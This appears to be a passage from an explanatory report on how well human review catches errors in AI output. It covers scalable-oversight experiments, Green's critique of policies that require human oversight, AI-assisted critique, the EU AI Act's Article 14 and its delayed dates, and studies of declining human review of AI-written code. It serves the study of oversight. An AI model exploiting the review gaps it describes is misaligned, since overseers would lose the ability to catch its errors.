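The participants were also too sure of some wrong answers. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exam questions. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

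The full design assumes that the experts have the skills and knowledge they need and make an honest effort, and it treats their judgment as the best available. But the graduate students who accepted "helium" in a question about water also had the knowledge and were trying to find errors. If the experts miss an error too, it counts as a success for the method.

The experiment's design makes this hard to discover because the experts compare the non-experts' model with one they supervised themselves. If both models write "average" for "median" and the experts overlook it in both, the models will look equally good. Non-experts can then match experts in the experiment even though both groups missed the same errors.

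Bowman and colleagues avoided the problem by using published answers to multiple-choice questions instead of expert judges. Wen and colleagues report that, for the questions about stories, three to five readers with no time limit had settled each answer. Published answers work for questions with four options, but a 20-page draft has no answer key. Collections of texts with known errors, such as *FindTheFlaws*, are an attempt to supply one.

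### The case for giving experts more time

Many of the worst results come from people in a hurry. Even when Bowman and colleagues combined the answers of all four people who had five minutes per story, only 50.0% were right, compared with 93.5% for a team without a time limit. Medical transcriptionists, whose whole job was to correct dictated notes, also caught a far larger share of serious errors than family doctors who edited drafts while answering many messages. On this view, organisations should give reviewers enough time before concluding that review doesn't work.

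Extra time is most useful when readers have something to compare the text with. The readers of the stories could look up the answers, and the transcriptionists could listen to the recording. The *BMJ*'s reviewers usually had days or weeks but still missed most of the major errors. Extra time also doesn't help a reader who sees no reason to stop at a word, and it reduces the time saved by using the draft.

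### The case against relying on a duty of review

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can make things worse. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All of them rest on the assumption that people can catch a system's mistakes, and Green found that most research contradicts it.

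London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges do overrule the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but doing so often makes the outcomes worse.

Green also argues that the duty gives false assurance. Suppose an agency will accept mistakes in up to 1% of its letters, and a model makes mistakes in 5%. If the agency assumes that its staff will catch 90% of the faulty letters, it expects 0.5% of all letters to go out with mistakes and adopts the model. If the staff catch only 40%, 3% of all letters go out with mistakes. Without the promise of review, the agency would have turned the model down. Green adds that when something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the employee who approved the output, not on the managers who chose the system.

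Most of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, which are harder to check than many language-model drafts because a judge can't look up whether a defendant will reoffend the way a clerk can look up a median salary. The argument about false assurance still applies wherever an organisation relies on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

Green would still allow human review, but an agency would have to justify using the system at all and show evidence that the planned form of review works. It could adopt the system only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. If a system is too unreliable to use without frequent corrections, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

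### The case for reviewing with AI help

The third position is that people should use models to check models, for example by reading model-written critiques. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws*, larger models were better at criticising their own work, and their critiques improved more with size than their summaries did. If that pattern continued, the critiques, unlike human attention, would improve faster than the drafts reviewers had to check.

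The main objection to having one language model review another's output is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes, as models did when they chose the same wrong answers in medical genetics.

These positions are closer than they seem. More time and AI help are both ways to raise the detection rate, and Green's demand for evidence applies to both. The case for AI help is strongest when the AI points the reviewer to something they can check, such as a quotation, because its value then depends less on whether the model is right. If a draft's errors could do serious harm, it would be reasonable to ask for a measured detection rate before relying on either.

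### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it isn't working properly
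- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

A separate provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and some uses in education and law enforcement. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*.

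Much everyday use of language models, such as summarising a report for a colleague, falls outside these categories. Where Article 14 applies, it doesn't set a minimum rate for detecting errors. Its most specific rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

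The requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it may sound, because someone can know about the bias and still have it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. A provider could satisfy the wording with an on-screen warning, but it would be hard to call that effective oversight.

### When there is more to review than people can read

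All of this assumes that someone reads the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study counted the pull requests of 802 developers. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

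The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times, but the number of people who reviewed them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Reviews by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%. If the earlier percentages describe early 2025, every 100 pull requests from that time correspond to the following numbers a year later:

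| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before in total, and on about as many each, so the fall from 39% to 21% doesn't mean that they had become lazy. The rest of the new code was approved without comment or had no human reader.

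The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the human reviews had never caught many serious defects.

But a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best fix. The count of reverts therefore leaves out defects that nobody has found, or that make the program harder to maintain years later. Changes labelled as AI-written may also tend to be the safer ones.

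An organisation would learn even less from counting corrections to reports or clinical notes than from counting corrections to code. A faulty program may crash or fail a test, but a summary with a wrong term still looks correct. If reviewers began to approve such summaries without reading them, the number of corrections could easily fall even if the summaries contained just as many errors.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects for AI research and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", but it was already only about 50% for the same group in early 2024. Overall, the gap between AI-written and other pull requests was much smaller, and it disappeared when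 the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem either. The survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) didn't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that developers often turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review, so the survey can't show how they would have managed without AI.

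He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much people review and how carefully, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The same would make sense for text. A hospital might send a model's appointment reminders unread and spend the time saved on discharge summaries, where a wrong dose could hurt someone. The hospital should also record which documents nobody read, because an approval without comments looks the same whether the reviewer spent ten minutes on the document or never opened it.
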